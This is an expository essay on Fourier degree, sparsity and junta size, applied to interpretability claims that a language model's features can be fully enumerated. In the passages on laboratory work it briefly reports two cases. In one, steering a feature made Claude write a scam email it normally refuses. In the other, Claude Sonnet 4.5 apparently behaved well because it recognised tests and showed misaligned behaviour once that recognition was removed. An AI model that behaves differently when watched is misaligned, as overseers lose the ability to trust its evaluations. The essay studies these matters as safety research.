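# Fourier degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size: three measures of a simple function, and which one an enumeration claim needs

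## Three measures of a simple function of on/off features

A function of on/off features takes n switches, each on or off, and returns a number. The number might be the output of a logic circuit, the winner of a two-candidate election in which each switch is a vote, or the score that a neural network gives to one possible next word when certain features are present in its input. There are 2^n ways to set n switches, which is about 10^30 when n = 100. A table of that size is too large to write out, so we can know such a function completely only if it is simple enough to have a shorter description.

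A function of on/off features can be simple in at least three ways, and the analysis of Boolean functions has a measure for each. Fourier degree is the size of the largest interaction, so it is low when no interaction involves more than two or three features. Fourier sparsity is the number of interactions, whatever their size. Junta size is the number of features the output depends on.

The difference matters to people who say they understand a neural network because they have listed its features, or the interactions between them. The list must be short enough to make and check, and the three kinds of simplicity keep different lists short. Published methods for producing these lists tend to assume one kind rather than argue for it. Researchers who develop the methods do not describe themselves as belonging to camps, so any case for one measure over another is a reconstruction from what the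 methods assume.

### The Fourier expansion

Each feature has the value +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. An input with n features is a point x = (x1, ..., xn) in the set {-1,+1}^n, and the function f assigns a real number to each point. If f has only two outputs, it is a two-valued function, often called "Boolean-valued". The two outputs are usually −1 and +1, but sometimes 0 and 1.

Every function of this kind, two-valued or not, equals a polynomial with one term for each group of variables. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, starts the subject from this fact:

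f(x) = Σ c(S) · x^S, summed over all groups S of variables.

Here x^S is the product of the variables in S, and the empty product is 1. No variable appears squared, because the square of ±1 is 1. The polynomial is the Fourier expansion of f, and the weight c(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S. O'Donnell traces the expansion to work by Walsh in 1923.

For any input a, the product of the n factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 is 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input, where at least one factor is zero. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all inputs a gives a polynomial that agrees with f everywhere, and multiplying out the brackets gives the expansion. The expansion is unique because the functions on 2^n points form a space of dimension 2^n and the 2^n products of distinct variables span it, so those products are linearly independent. For two variables, the function that is +1 when at least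 one feature is on and −1 otherwise is ½ + ½x1 + ½x2 − ½x1x2.

A product such as x1x2 is +1 when the two features are both on or both off, and −1 when they differ. In general, x^S is a parity, meaning that it depends only on whether an even or an odd number of the features in S are off. The Fourier expansion therefore describes a function as a weighted sum of parities, and an "interaction" here is a parity with nonzero weight.

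The weight c(S) is the average of f(x) · x^S over all 2^n inputs, which is the correlation between f and the parity of S. This formula works because different parities are uncorrelated. In the product of x^S and x^T, each variable that appears in both groups is squared, giving 1, so only the variables in exactly one group remain. When every switch is set by an independent fair coin flip, the product of those variables averages to 0.

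Majority of three outputs whichever of −1 and +1 occurs more often among x1, x2 and x3. It is small enough to work through by hand.

- Empty group: four of the eight inputs give +1 and four give −1, so the coefficient is 0.
- x1 alone: the majority agrees with x1 on six inputs and disagrees on the two where x2 and x3 both take the other value. The coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and by symmetry x2 and x3 have the same.
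- Pairs: turning all three switches over reverses the majority but leaves x1x2 as it was. The inputs cancel two by two, and every pair has coefficient 0.
- All three: on the two unanimous inputs the majority equals x1x2x3, and on the other six it is the opposite. The coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½.

Majority of three is ½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½x1x2x3. Half the sum alone would give 3/2 on a unanimous "on" vote and 1/2 on a two-to-one "on" vote, and the cubic term changes both to 1. The function needs a three-way interaction only because its output must be one of two values.

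### Parseval's identity and influence

By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients add up to the average of the squared output. When we square the expansion and average it, the cross terms vanish because different parities are uncorrelated, and only the squared coefficients remain because each x^S squared is 1. If the outputs are −1 and +1, the squared output is always 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1. For example, majority of three has four coefficients of size ½, and 4 × ¼ = 1. The coefficient of the empty group is the average output, so the other squared coefficients sum to the variance.

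The identity also implies that dropping terms from an expansion gives a mean squared error exactly equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (Zhang, 2024) uses the identity to equate learning a function to small mean squared error with learning its coefficients to small total squared error.

Influence measures how much one variable matters. We compute it for feature i by halving the difference between the outputs with i on and with i off, squaring the result, and averaging over all inputs. For outputs −1 and +1, the halved difference is either 0 or ±1, so the influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. In majority of three, x1 decides the result exactly when x2 and x3 disagree, which happens half the time, so its influence is ½.

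The Fourier expansion gives the same number without any flipping. Subtracting the "off" output from the "on" output cancels every term that lacks the variable and removes the variable from the rest. Parseval's identity then gives O'Donnell's formula: the influence of variable i is the sum of c(S)² over all groups S that contain i. For x1 in the majority function, those groups are {x1} and {x1, x2, x3}. Each contributes ¼, so the influence is ½, as before.

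Papers scale influence differently. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) redraws the variable at random instead of flipping it and does not halve the difference, which makes every influence twice as large. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) also uses the unhalved difference. The scaling does not affect junta size, which depends only on which influences are zero.

The total influence is the sum of the influences of all variables. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients, with each counted once for every variable in its group. For outputs −1 and +1, it is the average number of switches that would change the result if flipped alone. In a majority vote of three, the unanimous inputs have no such switch and the six two-to-one inputs have two each, so the average over the eight inputs is 12/8, or 3/2. This matches the sum of the three variables' influences, which are ½ each.

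### Degree, sparsity and junta size

The Fourier degree of f is the size of the largest group with a nonzero coefficient. f has degree at most d exactly when it is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d variables (this is one of O'Donnell's exercises). If f has degree at most d, its Fourier expansion is already such a sum. Conversely, the expansion of a function of d variables uses only those variables, and adding such expansions never creates a larger product. Low degree therefore means precisely that features act only in small groups, but it doesn't limit the number of groups.

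The Fourier sparsity of f is the number of its nonzero coefficients, whatever the size of their groups. A low sparsity means a simple function, even though "high sparsity" in ordinary English would suggest few terms. Takahashi, Miyamoto and Kunihiro (2026), in *Classical simulability of quantum circuits followed by sparse classical post-processing*, define both degree and sparsity for real-valued functions and call a function sparse when its sparsity is at most a known polynomial in the number of inputs.

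A variable is relevant if changing it alters the output on at least one input, or equivalently if its influence is above zero. The junta size of f is the number of relevant variables, and f is a k-junta if it has at most k of them. O'Donnell states the definition for two-valued functions, and Zhang uses it for real-valued functions.

Majority of three has degree 3, sparsity 4 and junta size 3.

Changing how inputs or outputs are coded has little effect on these measures. Swapping +1 and −1 for an input variable only reverses the signs of some coefficients. *Influence as soft sparsity* codes features as 1 and 0 and writes 2x − 1 wherever the ±1 version has x, which leaves every coefficient unchanged. (Multiplying out those brackets gives a different polynomial in the 0/1 variables, the product expansion, which has the same degree but generally a different number of terms.) Shifting or rescaling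 f leaves the degree and the relevant variables unchanged, but a shift can create or remove the constant term, changing the sparsity by one. For example, Takahashi and colleagues' simple example of a sparse function is parity with outputs 0 and 1, which has two nonzero coefficients instead of the one it has with outputs −1 and +1.

### What holds for every real function

Four inequalities relate the three measures, whatever values the function outputs. One follows from counting, and the other three follow from O'Donnell's formula for influence, which sums the squared coefficients of the groups containing a variable. That sum is zero only if every term is zero, so a variable is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one group with a nonzero coefficient. Given the full list of nonzero coefficients, the relevant variables are the union of the corresponding groups.

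Suppose first that f is a k-junta. Every group with a nonzero coefficient lies inside the set of k relevant variables. That set has 2^k subsets, each with at most k members, so f has degree at most k and sparsity at most 2^k.

Suppose instead that f has n variables and degree d. Its nonzero coefficients correspond to groups of at most d variables, so there are at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d) of them, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i variables out of n. Zhang notes that for fixed d this sum grows like n^d, which is far smaller than 2^n but can still be large. With a thousand features, degree 2 allows up to 500,501 nonzero coefficients and degree 3 allows up to 166,667,501.

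The last inequality bounds the number of relevant variables using both sparsity and degree. If f has sparsity s and degree d, it has s groups of at most d variables each, so at most sd variables are relevant. The function x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 meets this bound exactly, since it has two groups of three variables and all six variables are relevant.

Small junta size is thus the strictest of the three conditions for a real-valued function. A function that depends on k variables has degree at most k and sparsity at most 2^k. Conversely, low degree and low sparsity together limit the number of relevant variables, but neither is enough alone, as two ordinary functions show.

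### Five functions

| Function | Outputs | Fourier degree | Fourier sparsity | Junta size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum x1 + ... + xn | whole numbers from −n to n | 1 | n | n |
| Parity of n variables | −1, +1 | n | 1 | n |
| AND of k variables | 0, 1 | k | 2^k | k |
| Majority of three | −1, +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Address function, k address bits and 2^k data bits | −1, +1 | k + 1 | 4^k | k + 2^k |

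The sum is its own Fourier expansion. Each variable has coefficient 1 and influence 1, and turning a feature on raises the output by 2 regardless of the other features. The features therefore do not interact, but every one matters. A complete description has n entries, and omitting any of them introduces an error. Dividing the sum by n scales the outputs to between −1 and 1 and reduces each influence to 1/n², but all n variables stay relevant and the three measures do not change.

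Parity is the reverse case. With outputs −1 and +1 it is the single product x1x2...xn, so its only nonzero coefficient is on the interaction among all n features. Flipping any feature always changes the output, so each feature has influence 1 and the total influence is n, the largest possible for a function with outputs −1 and +1. When n > 3, every coefficient on an interaction among two or three features is zero. The sum, with n groups of one feature, and parity, with one group of n, both meet the sd bound exactly.

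The AND of k variables is 1 when all k features are on and 0 otherwise. It equals the product of the k factors (1 + x1)/2, ..., (1 + xk)/2, which expands into all 2^k possible products of the variables, each with coefficient 1/2^k. For k = 2 that is ¼(1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2). The squared coefficients add up to 2^k · 1/4^k = 1/2^k, which is the fraction of inputs on which the AND is 1, as Parseval's identity requires. The AND has the highest Fourier degree and sparsity possible for a function of k variables. Fourier sparsity counts the parities needed to write a function, so an AND of twenty features, though easy to state in English, has a sparsity of 1,048,576, with all coefficients equal.

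The AND also shows how sensitive the exact counts are to small changes in a function. Suppose we add one thousandth of the AND of all n variables to a function of those variables with degree below n. The output changes on only one of the 2^n inputs, and only by a thousandth. But the new function has degree n, all of its variables are relevant, and every coefficient that was zero now has size 1/(1000 · 2^n). A measurement on a real system could never detect such terms. Mathematicians therefore often use an approximate notion. O'Donnell calls the expansion of a function ε-concentrated on a collection of groups if the squared coefficients outside the collection sum to at most ε. By Parseval's identity, ignoring the terms outside the collection then gives a mean squared error of at most ε.

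Majority of three is well below the general limits. A function of three variables can have up to eight nonzero coefficients, but this one has four, because flipping all the inputs flips the output, which makes the coefficient of every even-sized set of variables zero. The sd bound allows up to twelve relevant variables, and this function has three.

The address function takes more explaining. It has k address bits and 2^k data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number, pick out one data bit, and the output is the value of that data bit. With one address bit x and two data bits y1 and y2 it outputs y1 when x is on and y2 when x is off:

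½(1 + x)·y1 + ½(1 − x)·y2 = ½y1 + ½y2 + ½x·y1 − ½x·y2.

That has four coefficients, degree 2 and three variables. For the general case, *Linear Sketching over F_2* (2016) writes the function as a sum over addresses, in which each data bit multiplies a product of k factors (1 ± x)/2 that equals 1 at its own address and 0 at every other. Each product expands into 2^k terms, and there are 2^k data bits. Different data bits never share a term, so nothing cancels and the total is 4^k coefficients, all of size 1/2^k. *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions* (2026) also describes each group as one data bit together with any subset of the address bits. The largest group has k + 1 members.

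Complexity theory and cryptography both use the address function heavily, and *On a Boolean function without bold folding in the spectrum support* (2026) points to its small decision tree. A decision tree reads variables one at a time and can use each answer to choose what to read next. For the address function, it reads the k address bits and then the one data bit they select. At k = 10 there are 1,034 variables, and the tree reads eleven of them on any input. An address bit has influence ½, because flipping it selects a different data bit, which differs from the first half the time. A data bit has influence 1/2^k, the chance that the address selects it. The total influence at k = 10 is 6, so on an average input only six of the 1,034 variables would change the output if flipped. All 1,034 are relevant, though, and the function has 1,048,576 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

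The address function is simple only by degree, which is 11. Its junta size is about a hundred times larger, and its sparsity about a hundred thousand times larger. The gap between degree and junta size cannot grow much wider than this for a two-valued function, since one of degree d has at most a constant times 2^d relevant variables, as Zhang notes. The sum x1 + ... + xn can exceed that limit only because it has more than two outputs.

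### What the on/off model leaves out

The theory makes two assumptions that features in an actual neural network don't meet. It treats each feature as either on or off, but real features take graded values. It also averages over uniformly random settings, in which each feature is on half the time, independently of the rest. Real features are off most of the time.

The polynomial does accept graded inputs. Another of O'Donnell's exercises shows that if we replace the variables with numbers between −1 and 1, the result is the average of f when each switch is set independently at random, with the corresponding number as its mean. This is a sensible way to fill in the values between fully off and fully on, but a network need not follow it. Its output could bend sharply at some intermediate strength of a feature. A theorem about the on/off function therefore constrains the network only at the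 extreme settings.

Rare features are easier to accommodate, at least in part. If each feature is on independently with probability p, we shift and rescale each variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, then build products from the rescaled variables. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* works in this setting, where Parseval's identity and the formula for influence keep their form, up to the constant factor. The general inequalities also hold, since their proofs use only these two facts.

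Of the three measures, only sparsity depends on p. Junta size is the same for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because its definition does not involve probabilities. Degree also stays the same, because shifting a variable adds smaller products to the expansion and only rescales the largest ones. Sparsity can change drastically. Shifting each factor of x1x2...xn by a nonzero constant and multiplying out produces all 2^n products, so for any p other than ½ the parity of ten variables has 1,024 nonzero coefficients instead of one. A statement about Fourier sparsity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of inputs.

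The distribution also affects which interactions seem important. Under uniform averaging, the AND of three features is on for one input in eight. If each feature is on one percent of the time, the AND is on for one input in a million. Parity of ten such features, the most erratic function in the table under uniform averaging, gives the same output on about 91 percent of inputs, mostly because all ten are usually off.

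Dependence between features is a bigger problem. Parseval's identity requires different products of features to be uncorrelated, which in turn requires the features to be independent. Features in a real network often occur together, as a feature for French text and one for a particular French word usually would. The products are then correlated, and squared coefficients no longer measure separate shares of the output. The relevant variables and the degree are still well defined as long as every on/off setting is a legitimate input. If some settings never occur, both can depend on which polynomial we choose to represent the function, because different polynomials can agree on every input that does occur.

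## What an enumeration claim asserts

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each number is the output of one artificial neuron. In large language models, few neurons respond to just one recognisable thing, so *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons that represents some property of the input.

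A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so when one feature is on, others appear faintly on too. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because two overlapping features are seldom on together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks with made-up features. One network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute value of 100 inputs. Each input needs two neurons if inputs don't share them, but when the inputs were rarely nonzero, the network could handle more than 40 of them.

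Because of superposition, researchers have to search for features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It computes a strength for each of many candidate features, sets negative strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features, so only a few are on at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 features, usually rounded to 34 million, and on average fewer than 300 were on for a given token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to scam emails. When the researchers forced the scam feature to a high value,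 the model wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write.

### Why researchers wanted a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing cannot provide this, since it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. They proposed identifying every feature and then making statements that begin "for all features". Features are the basic units of the network's computation, and a circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of that computation. If the list of features is complete, every circuit consists of items on it, so a researcher could use the list to rule out whole types of circuit, including types that nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues described this ability as "a significant step" towards such claims.

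Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. Without it, each feature would have its own neuron, so listing the neurons would list the features. Conversely, someone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to unfold the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Compressed sensing recovers many quantities from fewer measurements when most of the quantities are zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and solving superposition as the same problem.

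A full list of features would make it easy to establish that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but they write in a footnote that this "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world will represent its unpleasant parts too. They suggest a subtler claim, that no deceptive-behavior feature takes part in certain named circuits.

Two years later, Templeton and colleagues' results supported the footnote. They found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. In one case, they asked the model how to make methamphetamine, and it refused. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general one for harmful content, active on text about drugs, violence and abuse, so deleting every alarming feature could have made this model less safe.

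*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a co-author of the 2022 paper, states the goal more boldly: for safety, we want claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. Olah suggested that enumerating over a complete set of features might cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

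The phrase "in some sense" obscures a large gap between listing a model's features and describing its behaviour. A complete list of n features has only n entries, but the model's behaviour depends on which features are on together, and n features have 2^n on/off settings.

### Four claims under one word

Let f be a function of n features, each on or off, whose value measures some behaviour, such as the score a model gives to a false answer. The statement "We have enumerated the features" can mean at least four different things about f.

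- Non-participation: a named set of features plays no part in the behaviour. That is, none of them is a relevant variable of f.
- Coverage: someone has checked every interaction up to some size, for example every pair and every triple.
- Reconstruction: a given list of terms, added together, reproduces f, either exactly or with a small average error.
- "Never": no setting of the features produces the behaviour, so f stays below some threshold on all 2^n settings.

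The footnote's requirement in *Toy Models of Superposition* is non-participation, though in a circuit inside the model rather than in the final output. Olah's example is a "never" claim. Neither implies the other. If the deception features play no part in false answers, the model may still give false answers through other features. And a deception feature that only ever makes the model more likely to refuse takes part in the behaviour without ever causing it.

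Coverage describes a search, and what it implies about f depends on whether f has terms larger than those searched. For example, if f is the parity of four features, a perfect search up to triples finds nothing, although all four features are relevant.

A reconstruction with a small average error can also miss a rare disaster. Let f be the AND of thirty features. The prediction "always 0" needs no Fourier terms, and its mean squared error, averaged uniformly over all inputs, is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. But the claim that f is never 1 is false, because f is 1 when all thirty features are true.

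Published reconstruction figures often measure something other than how well a list of interactions reproduces the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the model's activations, but that figure measures only how well the features rebuild one layer's internal state.

"Never" is also ambiguous. It can range over all 2^n settings of the features or only over those that some input could produce. The wider version is safer but may be false for an irrelevant reason, such as a combination of features that no text could switch on. The narrower version is closer to what Olah wants, but establishing it requires knowing which combinations can occur.

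### The number of interactions

Thirty-four million features form about 5.8 × 10^14 pairs and 6.6 × 10^21 triples. At a million checks per second, the pairs would take about 18 years and the triples about 200 million years. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Excluding those still leaves roughly 7 × 10^13 pairs and 3 × 10^20 triples.

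The true numbers are probably much larger. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their list of features was orders of magnitude too short, even for the one layer they studied. Ten times as many features would make about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triples. Templeton and colleagues also estimated that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model took.

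The problem is far smaller for a single token. Three hundred active features form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, which a computer can list easily. But such a list explains only what happened on that token. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, understanding a model separately on each narrow range of inputs. They judged it unlikely to be enough, because a useful safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

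Nobody can check all these interactions or settings one by one. Each of the four claims therefore needs an assumption that rules out most interactions in advance: that each interaction involves few features, that there are few interactions, or that few features affect the behaviour.

### Whether a model has features to list

Counting features assumes that there is a definite set of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions of a feature and does not commit to one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four things researchers mean by the word: single neurons, directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Templeton and colleagues call their set incomplete without saying precisely what a complete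 one would be.

The data also don't determine a unique list. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes from Stanford, the features of a sparse autoencoder are not unique even if it rebuilds the activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. The choice of features affects how many variables each interaction involves, as well as how many interactions there are. For example, an effect of red squares involves one variable if the dictionary has a single feature for red squares, but it is an interaction between two variables if the dictionary has separate features for "red" and "square".

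A more radical objection is that some of what a model does may have no corresponding feature. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, a 2024 essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, makes this case, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might rank moves by applying a rule to the position, and we could then hope to find that rule inside the program. It might instead search through many possible continuations, and its preference for a move would then result from the whole search, with the reasons not written down anywhere. If a model's deception were like this, a complete list of features could omit it. Lucius Bushnaq's *Shortform* makes a related point, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

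Some quantities also vary continuously. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. When the researchers changed the activations within those six dimensions to match a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

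Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, present this as a case where two descriptions are both right, although it looks like a counterexample to discrete features. Ten dictionary features divide the curve between them, each active over a range of counts. For each of the 150 counts, the strengths of the two or three active features are enough to rebuild the activations quite closely. The features can therefore be listed, but the list breaks one simple object into many pieces and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". Olah had hoped that families of related features would make long lists manageable, much as good organisation makes a large database understandable.

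The reply works less well for features that are only on or off. As the count rises, each of the ten features turns on once and off once, so 150 counts produce at most 21 different on/off patterns, and most of the information is in how strongly the features are active. It is also unclear how far the result generalises. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested four other ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in three smaller models. Features divided up a one-dimensional curve when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. Representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent when the task required combining information from different positions or extracting meaning.

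### Laboratories and critics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer agree that a complete account of a model is worth pursuing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) lists six orientations in the field. One is "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Another is "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks.

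Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the first approach to the second. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the approximation error of dictionary methods "shows no signs of going away". The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, without a list of features. Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change on its behalf in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Earlier that year, Robert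 Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

Some critics felt vindicated. A researcher who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in the discussion below the DeepMind post. The 2024 essay's author, reviewing it later, thought that he had been too cautious and that far fewer people now believed autoencoder features were the model's true variables. Ronge and colleagues repeated the work of extracting and steering features on Llama 3.1, an open model. The basic results held up, but steering depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and they recommended prioritizing reliable prediction and control of outputs over interpreting the internals.

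The ambitious programme still has defenders. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, an OpenAI researcher argued in a personal capacity that full understanding is worth attempting because it is more likely to carry over to future systems. The post reports that the researcher's group made progress by training models with few connections. The group explained simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a comparable 2022 explanation needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. The researcher also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

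One reader replied that no human can hold all the detail of such a system in mind. The reader argued that looking up only the detail relevant to a question doesn't help, because a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.

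## The case for low degree as the measure that matters

Suppose a model's features never act jointly in groups of more than two. If the output depends on 1,000 features, we can measure it with all of them off, with each one on alone and with each pair on, and then calculate it for every other combination. That takes 500,501 measurements. Without the assumption, it would take 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

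The main argument for Fourier degree is that checking every interaction up to some size determines the whole function if its degree is no larger than that size. Such a check normally leaves larger interactions unknown, but this function has none. Degree also has an advantage over sparsity, since it does not depend on how often the features are on.

### Small groups determine the whole function

Let f(S) be the output when the features in the group S are on and all others are off. The product expansion writes f as a weighted sum of ANDs, and only the ANDs of groups inside S are 1, so

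f(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all groups T contained in S,

where a(T) is the weight of the AND of T. Inclusion-exclusion recovers the weights from the outputs:

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) · f(R), summed over all groups R contained in T.

For a single feature, this is the change in output from turning it on. For a pair i, j, it is f(ij) − f(i) − f(j) + f(∅), which is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not account for.

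To prove the formula in general, we replace each f(R) with its sum of weights. A weight a(U) then appears once for every R that contains U and lies inside T. If U is smaller than T, we pick a feature that is in T but not in U. The groups R come in pairs that differ only in that feature, and the two terms in each pair have opposite signs, so a(U) cancels. If U equals T, the only R is T, and a(T) appears once.

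Now let f have degree d. The product expansion has the same degree as the Fourier expansion, so a(T) is 0 whenever T has more than d features. The other weights depend only on the outputs for inputs with at most d features on. Those outputs therefore determine every weight, and the weights determine f on all 2^n inputs.

No other choice of inputs would need fewer measurements. The functions of 1,000 features with degree at most 2 form a space of dimension 500,501, so for any smaller set of inputs, some function in that space is 0 on all of them but not 0 everywhere. Instead of the all-off input, a researcher can also start from an intact model with every feature on and turn off at most d features at a time, because swapping the labels "on" and "off" doesn't change the degree.

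### Explaining a model up to a chosen order

Several methods for explaining a model's predictions calculate interactions up to a fixed size. They build on the Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its input features, such as the words of a film review. Each word's share is the average change in the output when that word is added, with the words added in random order. An interaction index also assigns shares to groups of features.

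*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) has the user choose a maximum group size k. A group smaller than k receives exactly its weight a(T) from the product expansion, and the groups of size k also absorb all larger interactions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead finds the polynomial of the chosen degree that best fits the output on all 2^n inputs, subject to an exact fit when all features are off and when all are on.

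Neither paper claims that models have low degree. But if the degree is at most the chosen order, both indices simply return a(T) for every group. They disagree only about where to put interactions that are too large. The AND of three features, explained with single features and pairs, shows the difference:

| | Measuring small groups | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to each feature | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
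| Credit to each pair | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Predicted output, two features on (true value 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Predicted output, all three on (true value 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both indices give the correct value for the last row, but only by assigning pairs an effect that no pair has. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this mixing and note that a larger k reduces it but makes the explanation longer.

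Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that such indices must consider about n^d groups, which in practice limits them to about 20 inputs, even though most of the interactions that matter in language models involve fewer than five.

### Interactions inside an autoencoder

The decoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds features up, so it has degree 1. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) raises the degree to 3 by adding pairwise and three-way terms. In its motivating example, an ordinary autoencoder needs a separate feature for the word "Starbucks", but PolySAE can form it from interacting "star" and "coffee" features.

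PolySAE uses dictionaries of 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. It computes a small number of weighted sums of the features, 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models, then squares and cubes each sum. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs of features, and cubing it produces products of triples. The problem became manageable only because low degree was combined with the assumption that all these interactions share a few common patterns.

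Koromilas and colleagues trained three variants of PolySAE on four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They then tested how well the single most informative feature classified text on six tasks. The mean F1 score rose by about 8 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.7 points for one variant on Gemma-2-2B to 12.3 points for one on GPT-2 Small. Among the 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 Small, 292,361 of about 50 million pairs had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these pairs on how well they matched the combined concept, and scored 8,550 of them above 0.9 out of 1.

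These results suggest that pairwise terms are useful, but they are weak evidence about degree. The design limits the degree to three, and the experiments include no four-way terms for comparison. The ordinary degree-1 decoder also rebuilt the activations about as well, with slightly lower error in seven of the twelve comparisons. And the polynomial describes only one layer's activations, which later layers can combine in more complicated ways to produce the output.

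### Measured interactions between learned features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how features interact in their effects on the model's behaviour. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They recorded a score such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They then fitted two functions to the scores from 256 subsets, one with only single-feature effects and one that also had pairwise effects, and tested both on 128 other subsets.

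In late layers, single effects left a median of only 1.5 to 8.2 percent of the variance unexplained across six tasks in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and pairs usually accounted for more than 60 percent of the remainder. The choice of features contributed to this result. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 directions with random rotations spanning the same space, the unexplained share rose in all 18 cases, in one case from 2.2 to 12 percent. A defender of degree as the right measure could fairly cite this as evidence that a model's behaviour is simple in terms of its learned features.

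Interactions were larger where more computation remained. In a number-comparison task at layer 8 of Llama-3.1 8B, single effects left 32 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 10 percent. Another experiment combined 16 published steering directions, each at a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Single effects left 64 percent of the variance unexplained and adding pairs reduced this to 39 percent, though part of this is fitting error rather than larger interactions.

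Two aspects of the method probably bias the results toward low degree. First, removing only half of each feature's contribution reduced the unexplained share in eight of nine cases. Any smooth function is roughly linear under small enough changes, so some of the simplicity may come from the size of the intervention. Second, the averages are taken over random subsets, in which about eight of the 16 features are on. The model's actual state, with all 16 on, is one of 65,536 possible inputs and has almost no effect on the average. I think the results are good evidence that terms involving at most two features work as an approximation in late layers, but no evidence that the degree is strictly limited to two.

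### Interactions too large for the tests

The theorem about small groups requires the degree to be at most d, which measurements on small groups can't establish. The AND of d + 1 features is 0 on every input with at most d features on. If every single feature and every pair among 1,000 gives an output of 0, the function may be 0 everywhere, or it may be any weighted sum of the 166,167,000 three-way ANDs. Ma and colleagues similarly say that the low-order effects fitted by their method contain no information about how much larger interactions contribute, so they check the fit on separate subsets.

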